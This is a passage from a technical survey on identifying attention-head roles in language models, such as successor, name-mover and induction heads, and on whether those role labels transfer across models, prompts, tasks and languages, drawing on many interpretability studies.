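| Country to capital | 0.97 → 0.00 (75) | 0.89 → 0.22 (19) | 0.84 → 0.29 (118) |
| Country to language | 1.00 → 0.08 (94) | 0.98 → 0.49 (30) | 0.96 → 0.90 (133) |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 → 0.20 (150) | 0.98 → 0.91 (69) | 0.98 → 0.85 (175) |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 → 0.46 (105) | 0.98 → 0.98 (35) | 0.98 → 0.98 (154) |
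| Word to first letter | 0.91 → 0.34 (150) | 1.00 → 0.02 (150) | 1.00 → 0.92 (250) |

Removing random heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.09 in these cases. For country to capital in Pythia 12B, removing random heads left accuracy at 0.95, while removing the high-scoring heads reduced it to zero without hurting two unrelated tasks. This is strong evidence that the score ranks heads sensibly, but weaker evidence for the 15% threshold, because only 31 heads pass it for that relation and the ablation removed 75. A control matched by layer would have been more convincing, because the random heads came from anywhere in the model and the labelled ones are mostly in the middle and upper layers.

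The results for Llama-3.1 70B are much less uniform. Removing 154 heads had no effect on pronouns, and removing 133 barely affected country to language. For pronouns, the labels may be poor, since their correlation with actual outputs is only 0.57 even in the forced version. Poor labels don't explain the country to language result, where the correlations are 0.94 and 0.88. Those heads promote the right language, but the model gets the answer without them, presumably through other heads or the MLP layers.

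### Relations that recur

Fourteen relations had enough pairs in all six models. Every model has at least one head above the threshold for ten of them: copying, name copying, first letter, capital, language, comparative, pronoun, past tense, antonym and synonym. Each of the other four (last letter, homophone, an object's broader category, and a job's place of work) has no head above the threshold in at least one model.

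A model may be able to perform a task even if none of its heads is labelled for it. Llama-3.1 8B has no head above the threshold for matching a word to its broader category, such as tiger to animal, yet it answers 74% of those questions correctly. Its best head scores about 0.15, so a slightly lower threshold would have included it.

The highest score for a given relation is often similar across models, which Elhelo and Geva see as support for universality. For the country-to-capital relation, it is 0.97 or 0.98 in GPT-2 xl and both Pythia models and 0.87 in Llama-3.1 70B, but only 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B. The number of heads with a given role varies far more, so the results fit weak universality better than strong universality. GPT-2 xl has 71 name-copying heads, while Llama-3.1 70B has 14 out of 5,120.

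Many heads have labels from more than one of the four categories of relation (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). They make up 38% of labelled heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Elhelo and Geva interpret this as a trend for heads in smaller models to have more functions, and suggest that grouped-query attention might explain why Llama-3.1 8B is an exception. But the two Pythia models have the same share as each other, as do the two Llama models, although one Llama model is almost nine times as large as the other. The differences could therefore come from the model family, including its tokenizer and training data, rather than from size.

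In the Llama models, heads in the same group often have the same label, or one promotes what another suppresses. Because these heads share a value matrix, counting them separately would exaggerate how common a role is.

### Successor heads

The successor head is an earlier, narrower application of the same idea. Gould and colleagues used eight series, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. A head succeeds on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day, so a head that picked days at random would be right about one time in seven. MAPS is stricter because it ranks the target against the whole vocabulary. Numerals make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head that only increments numerals might pass the 50% cutoff.

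By this test, successor heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, the top head scores eight times as high as the next one, so the label is clear. The role is common across architectures, but GPT-2 Large has no successor head, even though GPT-2 small and GPT-2 xl do.

Gould and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a limited set of recurring directions, on the output of Pythia 1.4B's first MLP layer, which the successor head reads. They found ten directions, which they call "mod 10" features, that track the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and for "February" and "second".

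Two further tests suggest that the features are real. A simple classifier trained only on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 other items, such as number words and months. When Gould and colleagues edited the head's input by subtracting the 5 feature from "fifth" and adding the 7 feature, the head promoted "eighth". Among edits that raised the last digit, 89% worked for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that lowered it mostly failed, because the head is biased towards larger values for reasons the features don't capture. The features didn't work at all for days or letters, so the head must increment those in some other way.

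Pythia 2.8B and a separately trained GPT-2 medium have the same kind of features. Gould and colleagues conclude that successor heads use similar features "in all cases", but they show this for only three models from two families, none of them Llama. On Roman numerals, which weren't among the original eight series, all the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters did well, but the original Llama-7B did not. Gould and colleagues claim only weak universality, which the evidence supports.

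Even where the label "successor head" fits, it describes only part of what the head does. On a sample of ordinary text, incrementing accounted for about a third of the improvement that Pythia 1.4B's successor head made to the model's predictions. Completing acronyms, copying earlier words and predicting some larger number each accounted for about a tenth.

A test based on attention gives different results for this role. In each of three models, Xu selected the five heads that attended most selectively from the last item of a series to itself. Removing them lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B and by 1.7 points in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, removing them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. All five selected heads in OLMo were in the first layer and run before the first MLP layer produces any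 output, so they can't be successor heads in the sense Gould and colleagues describe. Xu didn't compute the weight-based score, so these models may have successor heads that the attention test missed.

### What the OV matrix leaves out

MAPS and the successor score describe what a head would write if it attended to a given token, not whether it ever does. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit provides labels to compare with. Elhelo and Geva found that all three name-movers count as name copiers and both negative name-movers as name suppressors. But 21 other heads also count as name copiers, and only six of those are known backup name-movers. One of the 24, head 8.11, scores 0.88 from its weights, but how often it copies names depends on the prompt. When the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promotes that name 23% of the time, compared with 92% when the prompt first gives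 examples of names being repeated.

MAPS can't distinguish an induction head from other heads that copy, because the difference lies in where they attend. It also can't identify roles that don't map words to words, such as those of previous-token and S-inhibition heads. Elhelo and Geva find few labelled heads in early layers, perhaps because those layers don't yet work in terms of output words.

The need for single-token pairs is less of a problem. When heads were tested on source words that split into several tokens, the correlation stayed within 0.05 of the single-token result, or improved, in 53 of 64 comparisons. But the scores did not always predict behaviour well. For name copying in Pythia 12B with free attention, the correlation was 0.38 with single tokens and 0.33 with several. The targets still had to be single tokens.

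MAPS can also miss roles that aren't on its predefined list. To find these, Elhelo and Geva take the 30 tokens that a head's OV matrix amplifies most, list the five words it promotes for each, and ask GPT-4o to describe the pattern. For example, one head in Pythia 6.9B maps a period of time to the next longer one, such as week to month and month to year. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl. In a sample of 272 heads, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern. In most of its errors, GPT-4o reported a pattern that the reviewers couldn't see.

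### Adding the attention weights

Predicting attention from weights is harder, because a head's attention depends on the tokens and their positions. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) tried this for first-layer heads, whose inputs are simple enough to write down. On real text, one head attended to the nearest tokens, as predicted from its position weights. Another attended mostly to the current token, because its strong attention to identical tokens outweighed the effect of distance.

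Other work compares the weights of two heads to see whether one reads what the other writes. This matters for roles that are defined by such connections. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for this, based on the size of the product of the two heads' matrices. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few strong directions can dominate that score and that routine simplification of the weights changes it. They measure only how far the directions overlap:

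$$PK=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i$$

In GPT-2 small, each head writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream and reads its queries from another. The angles $\theta_i$ measure how closely these two subspaces align. $PK$ is 64 if they coincide, 0 if they are orthogonal, and about 5.3 on average for two random subspaces.

The highest-scoring links include those from an S-inhibition head to the queries of a name-mover and from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, both of which match the known circuits. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that their method recovered known connections in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B more clearly than the composition score did. The method doesn't assign roles by itself, because the labels came from earlier studies and attention scores. Some heads, such as head 4.7 in GPT-2 small, also score highly with many partners, so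 a strong link needn't indicate a specific role.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the whole task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received the weights of three small transformers trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, with the embeddings removed. Without embeddings, methods like MAPS can't build the table they need. Claude could calculate with the weights but couldn't run the networks. It analysed the QK and OV matrices and tested which heads feed into which. Its answers included the true induction head in all 15 attempts.

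Its answers for the Japanese model were exact, but for the other two it usually named extra heads with low induction scores. It also never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer and this one was in the third. Kundu measured one induction head in each network, always in the last layer. The networks have only 24 heads each, and finding a role among a thousand heads would be a much harder test.

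A single head may also be the wrong unit for a role. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the QK and OV matrices of individual heads into directions and finds several distinct functions within one head. Conversely, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into functional parts and finds that behaviours such as attending to the previous token usually span several heads, so no single head's weights would reveal the whole behaviour. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks down the QK and OV weights of heads in the IOI circuit and still recovers the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover behaviour that Wang and colleagues described, although it confirms these by running the model on IOI prompts.

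## Learned representations of heads that work on unseen models

Hand-written scores and word lists define a role in advance. A learned method instead uses examples from some models to learn what similar heads have in common, then applies this to other models. To do that, it has to relate the heads of one model to those of another, and it can't match them by their index numbers.

### Why head numbers don't match

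Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, tested whether heads with the same number behave alike, using a measure called the lookback ratio. For each head and each word the model writes, the ratio compares the head's average attention to the prompt, $\bar A_p$, with its average attention to what the model has written so far, $\bar A_r$:

$$\rho=\frac{\bar A_p}{\bar A_p+\bar A_r}$$

Earlier work had linked low ratios to hallucinations, meaning claims that the source text doesn't support. Bar-Shalom and colleagues examined descriptions of a restaurant that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had written from a record of its details. Both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although it closes on Mondays. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so heads can be paired across the models by layer and number. At the word "Sunday", the correlation between the two models' ratios across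 these 1,024 pairs was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had nearly the highest possible ratio in Llama and a ratio near zero in Mistral. Over 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

Within a layer, we should expect this because the heads' outputs are added together, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In practice, the model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix, in which each head has its own block. If we swap the query, key and value weights of heads 3 and 7, along with their blocks of the output matrix, the model still computes the same function. Thirty-two heads can be arranged in about $2.6\times10^{35}$ orders, each layer can have a different one, and nothing in training favours any of them. Grouped-query attention allows fewer orders, because heads that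 share keys and values have to stay in the same group.

Layers have no such symmetry, since each one works on the output of those before it. The order of heads within a layer therefore can't fully explain a correlation near zero. If the lookback ratio changed with depth in the same way in both models, heads in the same layer of each model would still have somewhat similar ratios, whatever their order. Either the ratio changes with depth differently in the two models, or the differences between heads within a layer are large enough to hide a shared trend. The result also doesn't show whether Mistral has the same kinds of head in different places or different kinds.

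### Embedding attention patterns

Attention patterns from different models have the same format, so a researcher can compare heads by their patterns and ignore their numbers.

Ivanitskiy, Diniz Behn and Wu Fung (2025), in *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, use this idea to define a distance between heads. They run several models on varied prompts and calculate hand-designed features for every attention pattern, then normalise the features and compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the patterns differ most. Each head becomes a cloud of points, one for each pattern it produced. The distances between clouds give every head a position in a shared space, where heads with similar patterns lie close together. Researchers can use the project's interactive tools to find a head's nearest neighbours and look up known classes of heads.

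Roles would transfer in such a space only if induction heads from different models were closer to each other than to the other heads in their own models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues cite the project for the weaker finding that patterns recur across models, but possibly at different layers and heads. Even then, name-movers and negative name-movers would probably be close together, since the space is built only from attention patterns.

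Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones. Their network, AP-MAE, is a vision transformer that treats an attention pattern as a single-channel image of 256 by 256 pixels. During training they hide half of the image's patches and the network has to fill them in, so it must learn which shapes are common, such as diagonals and vertical stripes. Its 512-number summary of the image serves as the embedding. Katzy and colleagues first put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and the network couldn't reconstruct the raw patterns.

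According to the paper's abstract, AP-MAE "generalizes across unseen models with minimal degradation". These models all belong to one family of code models, StarCoder2. Katzy and colleagues trained a separate AP-MAE on each of three sizes (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters) and tested it on the other two, always with Java code. Reconstruction error was higher than on the model the AP-MAE was trained on, by 5 to 10% between the 3B and 7B models and by 22 to 40% when one of the pair was the 15B model. They point out that these differences are often within one standard deviation. But that seems to be the spread between individual patterns, and a difference in averages can be smaller than that spread and still be real. These results don't show whether AP-MAE would work on Llama or on English text.

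Good reconstruction wouldn't show that roles transfer either, since a network can complete a diagonal without any information about what the head is for. Katzy and colleagues also clustered the patterns separately for each head, which produced up to 1,920 clusterings per model. Clusters from different heads therefore have no defined relation to each other, even within the same model.

Katzy and colleagues compared one type of pattern to an induction head by eye. Its strongest attention is on the last few tokens, with weaker parallel bands further back, which fits a previous-token head at least as well. A very similar pattern also appeared on random tokens, which would have given an induction head hardly any repeats to match. The clusters carry some information about whether the model's next token is correct, since a classifier that used them was 55 to 70% accurate, compared with 50% by chance.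 However, Katzy and colleagues trained a new classifier for every model and task.

### Freezing a template

A template is the simplest thing to transfer from one model to another. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) made two templates from Llama-3.1-70B and applied them unchanged to 16 other models. The task was to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They looked for heads that resembled recordings of people's brain activity on the same task. A head resembles the recordings if sequences that produce similar brain responses also produce similar outputs from the head.

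Pinier and colleagues took the 20 heads that most resembled the recordings and measured each head's attention to each of the seven visible symbols in eight types of sequence. The resulting 56-number profiles formed three clusters. The heads in one cluster, which the researchers call novelty heads, mostly attended to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. The heads in another, called repetition heads, attended to repeated symbols. The researchers used the average profile of each of these two clusters as a template.

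To label a head in another model, they computed the head's profile on the same task, removed its general preference for certain positions, and correlated the result with each template. A correlation above 0.50 counted as a match. The 16 new models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and include Llama and Qwen models, Phi-4, and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. The templates and the cutoff stayed fixed for these models, so this is a valid test of transfer.

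The templates matched too many heads. Averaged over all 17 models, including the original one, 46.7% of heads matched the novelty template and 17.5% matched the repetition template. A label that fits almost half of a model's heads can't identify a specialised role. Heads that strongly matched one template also tended to be the opposite of the other (correlation −0.83), so the two templates seem to sort heads along a single scale and may not describe separate roles.

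Pinier and colleagues also clustered the 20 most brain-like heads in each model from scratch. One of the three largest clusters resembled the novelty template in all 17 models, and one resembled the repetition template in 13, so the profiles don't appear only because the researchers looked for them. Still, a profile shared by nearly half of all heads is very likely to turn up in any group of 20.

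Pinier and colleagues ablated heads in order of their similarity to a template and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after ablating the same number of random heads.

| Heads removed in order of | Largest extra loss of accuracy compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Causal effect on the answer | 42.6 points |
| Similarity to the repetition template | 11.2 points |
| Similarity to the novelty template | 0.3 points |

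Over most of the range, removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random ones. With 30% of heads removed, accuracy was 14 points higher than after random removal. The novelty template therefore carries some information over to new models, but it finds heads that the task can largely do without. Pinier and colleagues stress that the two names describe attention, not function. Removing heads by the causal ranking did far more damage, but they had to measure that ranking anew in every model, so it isn't a classifier that transfers in the same sense.

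Another option is to transfer the procedure and let it form new groups in each model. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) does this with two models of protein sequences, ESM-3 and ESM-C. It reports that clustering the heads in one ESM-C circuit by their attention gives the same types as in ESM-3: 62 heads that attend at fixed distances, 28 that favour certain amino acids, and 12 induction heads. But ESM-C wasn't a blind test, since the researchers chose three clusters partly because that number gave the most interpretable groups, and they matched the groups to roles by inspection.

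### A network that ignores head order

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' network, LEMON, predicts whether a language model is hallucinating. They designed it so that the order of the heads can't affect the answer, which means they don't have to match heads. LEMON represents a text as a graph, with the tokens as nodes and an arrow wherever one token attends strongly enough to another. Each arrow has a table of attention weights with one entry for every layer and head.

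The simpler of two versions applies the same small network to each entry of the table separately, then averages the results over all layers and heads. Swapping two heads therefore doesn't change the output, and the method works for any number of heads. The other version combines information across heads and layers but still treats all heads in a layer alike. Both versions also receive the probability that the language model assigned to each token it generated.

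Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each of the six had been the test model. The percentages below give the probability, averaged over three kinds of text, that a hallucinated passage gets a higher hallucination score than a sound one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
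| Lookback ratios, heads paired by number | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratios, heads aligned first | 57.1 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 59.8 |
| Token probabilities, trained network | 64.5 |
| LEMON without its indifference to head order | 58.7 |
| LEMON, heads processed separately, no token probabilities | 65.6 |
| LEMON, heads exchange information | 67.8 |
| LEMON, heads processed separately | 69.4 |

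A classifier that relies on head numbers performs close to chance on a new model. Aligning the heads first improves the result by almost 6 points, but LEMON scores another 12 points higher. Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that alignment is inferior to a network that ignores order, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The alignment pairs layers by relative depth and then pairs heads so that their average lookback ratios are as close as possible. It therefore matches heads using only one number per head, estimated from a single response, and two heads with unrelated roles can easily have the same average. The aligned ratios then go into a simple linear classifier, while LEMON receives the attention graph and the token probabilities.

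The version of LEMON that depends on head order is a fairer comparison because it has the same inputs. It scores 58.7, against 67.8 for the version in which heads exchange information, which is good evidence that relying on head order hurts transfer. The table also shows that attention contributes less than the headline result suggests. A trained network that sees only token probabilities scores 64.5, so adding attention gains about 5 points.

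LEMON also worked on ten more models it had never trained on, including Pythia models and a SmolLM2 model with only nine heads per layer, using two new sets of questions. It scored about 67.5 on average, compared with 53.8 for untrained token probabilities, but did worse than the probabilities on Phi-4-mini. A version trained to predict from the prompt whether a jailbreak would get the model to produce harmful content scored 63 to 65, compared with 58.5 for the best alternative. In total, the tests cover 16 models and six datasets. The hallucination labels are noisy because another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, supplied them for three of the six training models, and an audit found that it often flagged claims the source supported.

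LEMON never assigns a role to a head. But its simpler version works, which shows that one function applied to every head can extract a signal that means roughly the same thing in different models. A role classifier for unseen models would need signals like that. Because the signal is averaged across heads, however, we can't tell whether it comes from a few specialised heads or a slight shift in all of them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest using LEMON to locate important heads, but leave this to future work.

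### What models share token by token

There is a reason to suspect that much of the shared signal doesn't depend on roles. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention in 67 open models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. For each head $h$ and token $j$, they calculated the average attention the token receives, weighted by the size of what the head writes when it reads that token:

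$$m^{(h)}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\lVert W^{(h)}_{OV}x_j\rVert$$

Adding this up over all heads gives the total attention each token receives. On 850 documents, after correcting for position, each model's totals had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 models, compared with only 0.02 with the consensus for a different document. Agreement between two models ranged from 0.97 for a model and its instruction-tuned version to 0.76 for models from different labs with different training data.

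Adding up over tokens instead gives each head's share of the model's total attention. These shares are very stable within a model. Maiorca and colleagues write that heads of different models "have no correspondence", so they grouped the heads into ten bands by relative depth to compare models. On these bands, the average correlation was 0.99 between two halves of the documents for the same model, but 0.37 between models with different architectures.

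The 0.37 score only measures whether two models concentrate their attention at similar depths. It is not evidence against shared roles, because two models could have the same induction heads and name-movers in different layers and still get a low score.

Maiorca and colleagues attribute the models' agreement on tokens to their similar predictions. They prove that if two sufficiently smooth models give nearly the same logits, even after small changes to any one input vector, then each token must have a similar influence on both models' outputs. The proof also assumes that the influence of distant tokens fades and that the latest token always matters. Total attention is a reasonable proxy for this influence, with an average correlation of 0.64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention heads, also agrees with the transformers' attention totals. So the agreement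 seems to come from what the models have learned to predict, and doesn't require them to divide the work among heads in the same way. If one model attended to "Mary" with a single head and another spread the same amount of attention over six, their totals would match, but a role classifier would have to find one head in the first model and six in the second.

LEMON also averages over heads, so it could be relying mainly on these shared totals. But it processes each head's attention before averaging, so it can use more than the total. Training the same network on attention already averaged over heads would be a good check. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' closest comparison is a jailbreak baseline that averages the attention paid to the system prompt over all heads. It scored 58.5 against LEMON's 65.0, but it involved no training, so the gap doesn't show how much the individual heads add.

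### The missing supervised test

The direct way to test whether a learned role classifier transfers is to train it on heads with known roles in some models and evaluate it on heads in others. No published study seems to do this. Bar-Shalom and colleagues believe they are the first to monitor unseen models with a learned order-independent function instead of matching heads by hand-made procedures, but their training labels describe answers, not heads.

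Suitable labels are hard to find. Most large sets of role labels come from attention scores, and a classifier that takes attention patterns as input and trains on such labels would mostly learn to reproduce the score, including its mistakes.

Labels based on scores are also unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles by applying thresholds to attention statistics, and halving or doubling the thresholds changes 7 to 35% of the labels. Labels from repeated draws agree for only 77 to 87% of heads. The labels depend on the definition of an induction head, too. The paper's main definition is a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, which Wang and colleagues would call a duplicate-token head. Using the token after that copy, as Olsson and colleagues do, gives the same label for 86.9% of heads. A classifier that matched 85% of such labels in a new model might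 be about as accurate as the labels allow.

Circuit studies provide better labels, but very few. In GPT-2 small, a classifier that labeled every head "no role" would be right about the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit, or 82%, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure. A useful test would report how many of the heads with each role the classifier found and how many of its labels were wrong. It would also hold out whole model families, because we can't tell from AP-MAE's results on other sizes of StarCoder2 what happens outside that family.

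The learned classifier would also have to beat hand-written scores applied without changes. That may be hard for induction heads, since their score needs no training. A learned classifier would be more useful for roles such as S-inhibition, which have no simple attention score, but researchers would first have to trace those heads in enough models to train and test it.

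## Do heads keep their roles on other tasks?

A head keeps its number across tasks within one model, so there is no need to match heads. However, a head can matter on two tasks without doing the same thing on both. The cancellers in Pythia 410M, for example, also mattered on antonyms, but there they pushed toward the right answer. Ablation and patching can show that the model uses a head on both tasks, but showing that the head does the same thing on both takes evidence about what it reads, what it writes, and how later heads use its output.

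### From names to colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best evidence for stable roles. It compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. Colored Objects gives the model a solved example and then a new question. The prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. Although the two tasks look different, both require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

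Merullo and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output in three stages, keeping the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads this identified, 25 (78%) belong to both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, four belong only to the IOI circuit and three only to the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of heads the same sizes as these circuits would share about two heads.

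Most of the shared heads also seem to do the same thing in both tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "pencil", as they detect the second "John" in IOI. The name-movers copy colours. The more they attend to a colour word, the more they promote it. "Name-mover" is therefore too narrow a label, and Merullo and colleagues call them mover heads.

The tasks differ in what directs the movers' attention. In IOI, three inhibition heads shift it away from the repeated name, and a negative mover lowers that name's logit. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the negative mover mostly attends to the first token. Three other heads, called content gatherers, pass the movers information about which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to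 35%, close to chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads left it at about 50%.

GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues tried to supply the missing step by making the idle heads split their attention between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
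|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

This intervention doesn't let the model solve the task by itself, because the researchers had to know the answer to point the heads at the wrong colours. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through the movers. After the intervention, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the inhibition heads can still perform their IOI role on the colours task, although the model doesn't normally use them for it.

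In larger models, tasks can share a role without sharing their most important heads. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each of two tasks, IOI and Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, even though none of them was in the top ten for that task.

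### How much overlap to expect

The 78% figure is probably higher than typical, since Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. They found much less overlap on two other tasks. When GPT-2 Medium had to complete a range of years with a later year, only three of the 18 components in its circuit were also in the IOI circuit. When it had to name a country's capital, four of the 16 components were also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. These counts include MLP blocks and use a different denominator, so they aren't directly comparable with 78%.

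All four components shared with the capitals task are movers. They attend to "France" and promote "Paris", so they don't copy the token they attend to. Early MLP blocks may already have added information about Paris at that position, in which case the heads are still copying information from it. Whether they keep their role depends on whether we define it as copying a token or copying information.

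Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, question whether overlap is evidence of a shared algorithm. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with two automated methods. With one method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, measured the same way as the 78%. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method and 5.4 for the other.

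This is a good reason not to rely on overlap figures alone, but it is weaker evidence about attention heads. Of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks and only three were heads, one of which was an attention sink. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues' circuit for Colored Objects contains only heads, and they checked what the main groups do.

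### Changing only the prompt

A smaller change is to keep the task and reword the prompt. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds "Mary was happy" to the middle of the IOI prompt, so that both names occur twice and discarding the repeated name should no longer work. GPT-2 small still favors "Mary" with about 89% confidence. A second variant mentions Mary three times.

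The table shows the average gap between the two names' logits, where a larger gap favours the right answer.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the new prompts only because researchers test a circuit by disabling every connection outside it. The disabled connections include those that would let the duplicate-token heads detect the second "Mary". The isolated circuit therefore detects only the repeated "John", so it avoids "John" and gets the right answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

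Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit the model uses on each variant. They found the same 26 heads in both, with the original 110 connections plus 10 more for the first variant and 20 more for the second. The expanded circuits account for a little under 80% of the full model's logit gap.

The model reuses all the heads, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that the heads keep their functions. That is broadly right, but some labels need changing. Head 8.6 responds to any repeated name, so it doesn't specifically inhibit the subject. Head 2.2, labelled as a previous-token head, strongly favours whichever name came first in the prompt. The attention patterns were also most stable in the isolated circuit. Several heads, including the name-movers, changed more in the full model.

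uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept the standard IOI prompts and looked for the ones on which the circuit does worst. They ran the circuit on 1,000 sentences, replacing the activity outside it with activity from each of 1,000 other sentences. They measured the difference between the circuit's predictions and the full model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 5.2 and the worst case 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

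This test is strict, because the replacement sentences could have a different object and place, and the KL divergence covers every possible next token. Wang and colleagues built the circuit to explain the choice between two names. The failures show that the circuit leaves out something the model uses, but the name-movers may still copy names.

A prompt can present a task through an instruction or through examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that, on average, 73% of the heads it associates with representing a task are the same for both kinds of prompt, and that these shared heads produce the same outputs. When different tasks reuse a head, its outputs often differ.

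When two tasks share an answer format, heads can seem to keep their roles more than they do. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that heads selected on symbolic prompts still have some effect on prompts in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt call for a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might only help produce that answer.

### Changing the language

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families. Each prompt contains a verb, an instruction to give its present tense, and a pronoun, so the model has to produce, for example, "speaks" after "she". They patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first pronoun's verb form. This gave a map of the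 important heads for each language, and they compared these maps only within the same model.

The maps were more alike for two languages that mark agreement than for one that does and one that doesn't. English marks agreement only in the third person singular, and its map became more like those of the other languages that mark agreement in exactly those cases. This suggests that the models reuse heads when the grammatical operation is the same. However, the prompts were highly artificial and included only verbs that the model conjugated correctly.

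To test whether the heads also do the same thing, Gidi and colleagues took the 20 most important heads for each language and compared those that two languages shared. For each head, they measured how much attention went to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. These profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93 across languages.

A cosine similarity of 0.93 doesn't rule out substantial differences in what the heads do, because a profile of three numbers is very coarse and on average about 69% of the attention falls under "everything else". Important heads put 29% of their attention on the pronoun in languages with agreement and 18% in those without, a difference that Gidi and colleagues describe as stark. Yet the average profiles of these two groups would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The score also covers only where the heads read, not what they write.

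### Moving a head's output into another prompt

A stricter test is to move a head's output to a different prompt and see whether its supposed function carries over. Quirke (2026) ran this test in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times.

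Quirke asks four questions about a head:

- Is it necessary? Removing it should hurt one family of prompts more than the others.
- Is it decodable? A simple classifier should be able to read the type of task from its output.
- Is the damage reversible? After ablation, restoring the head's own output on the same prompt should repair the damage.
- Does it transfer? Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

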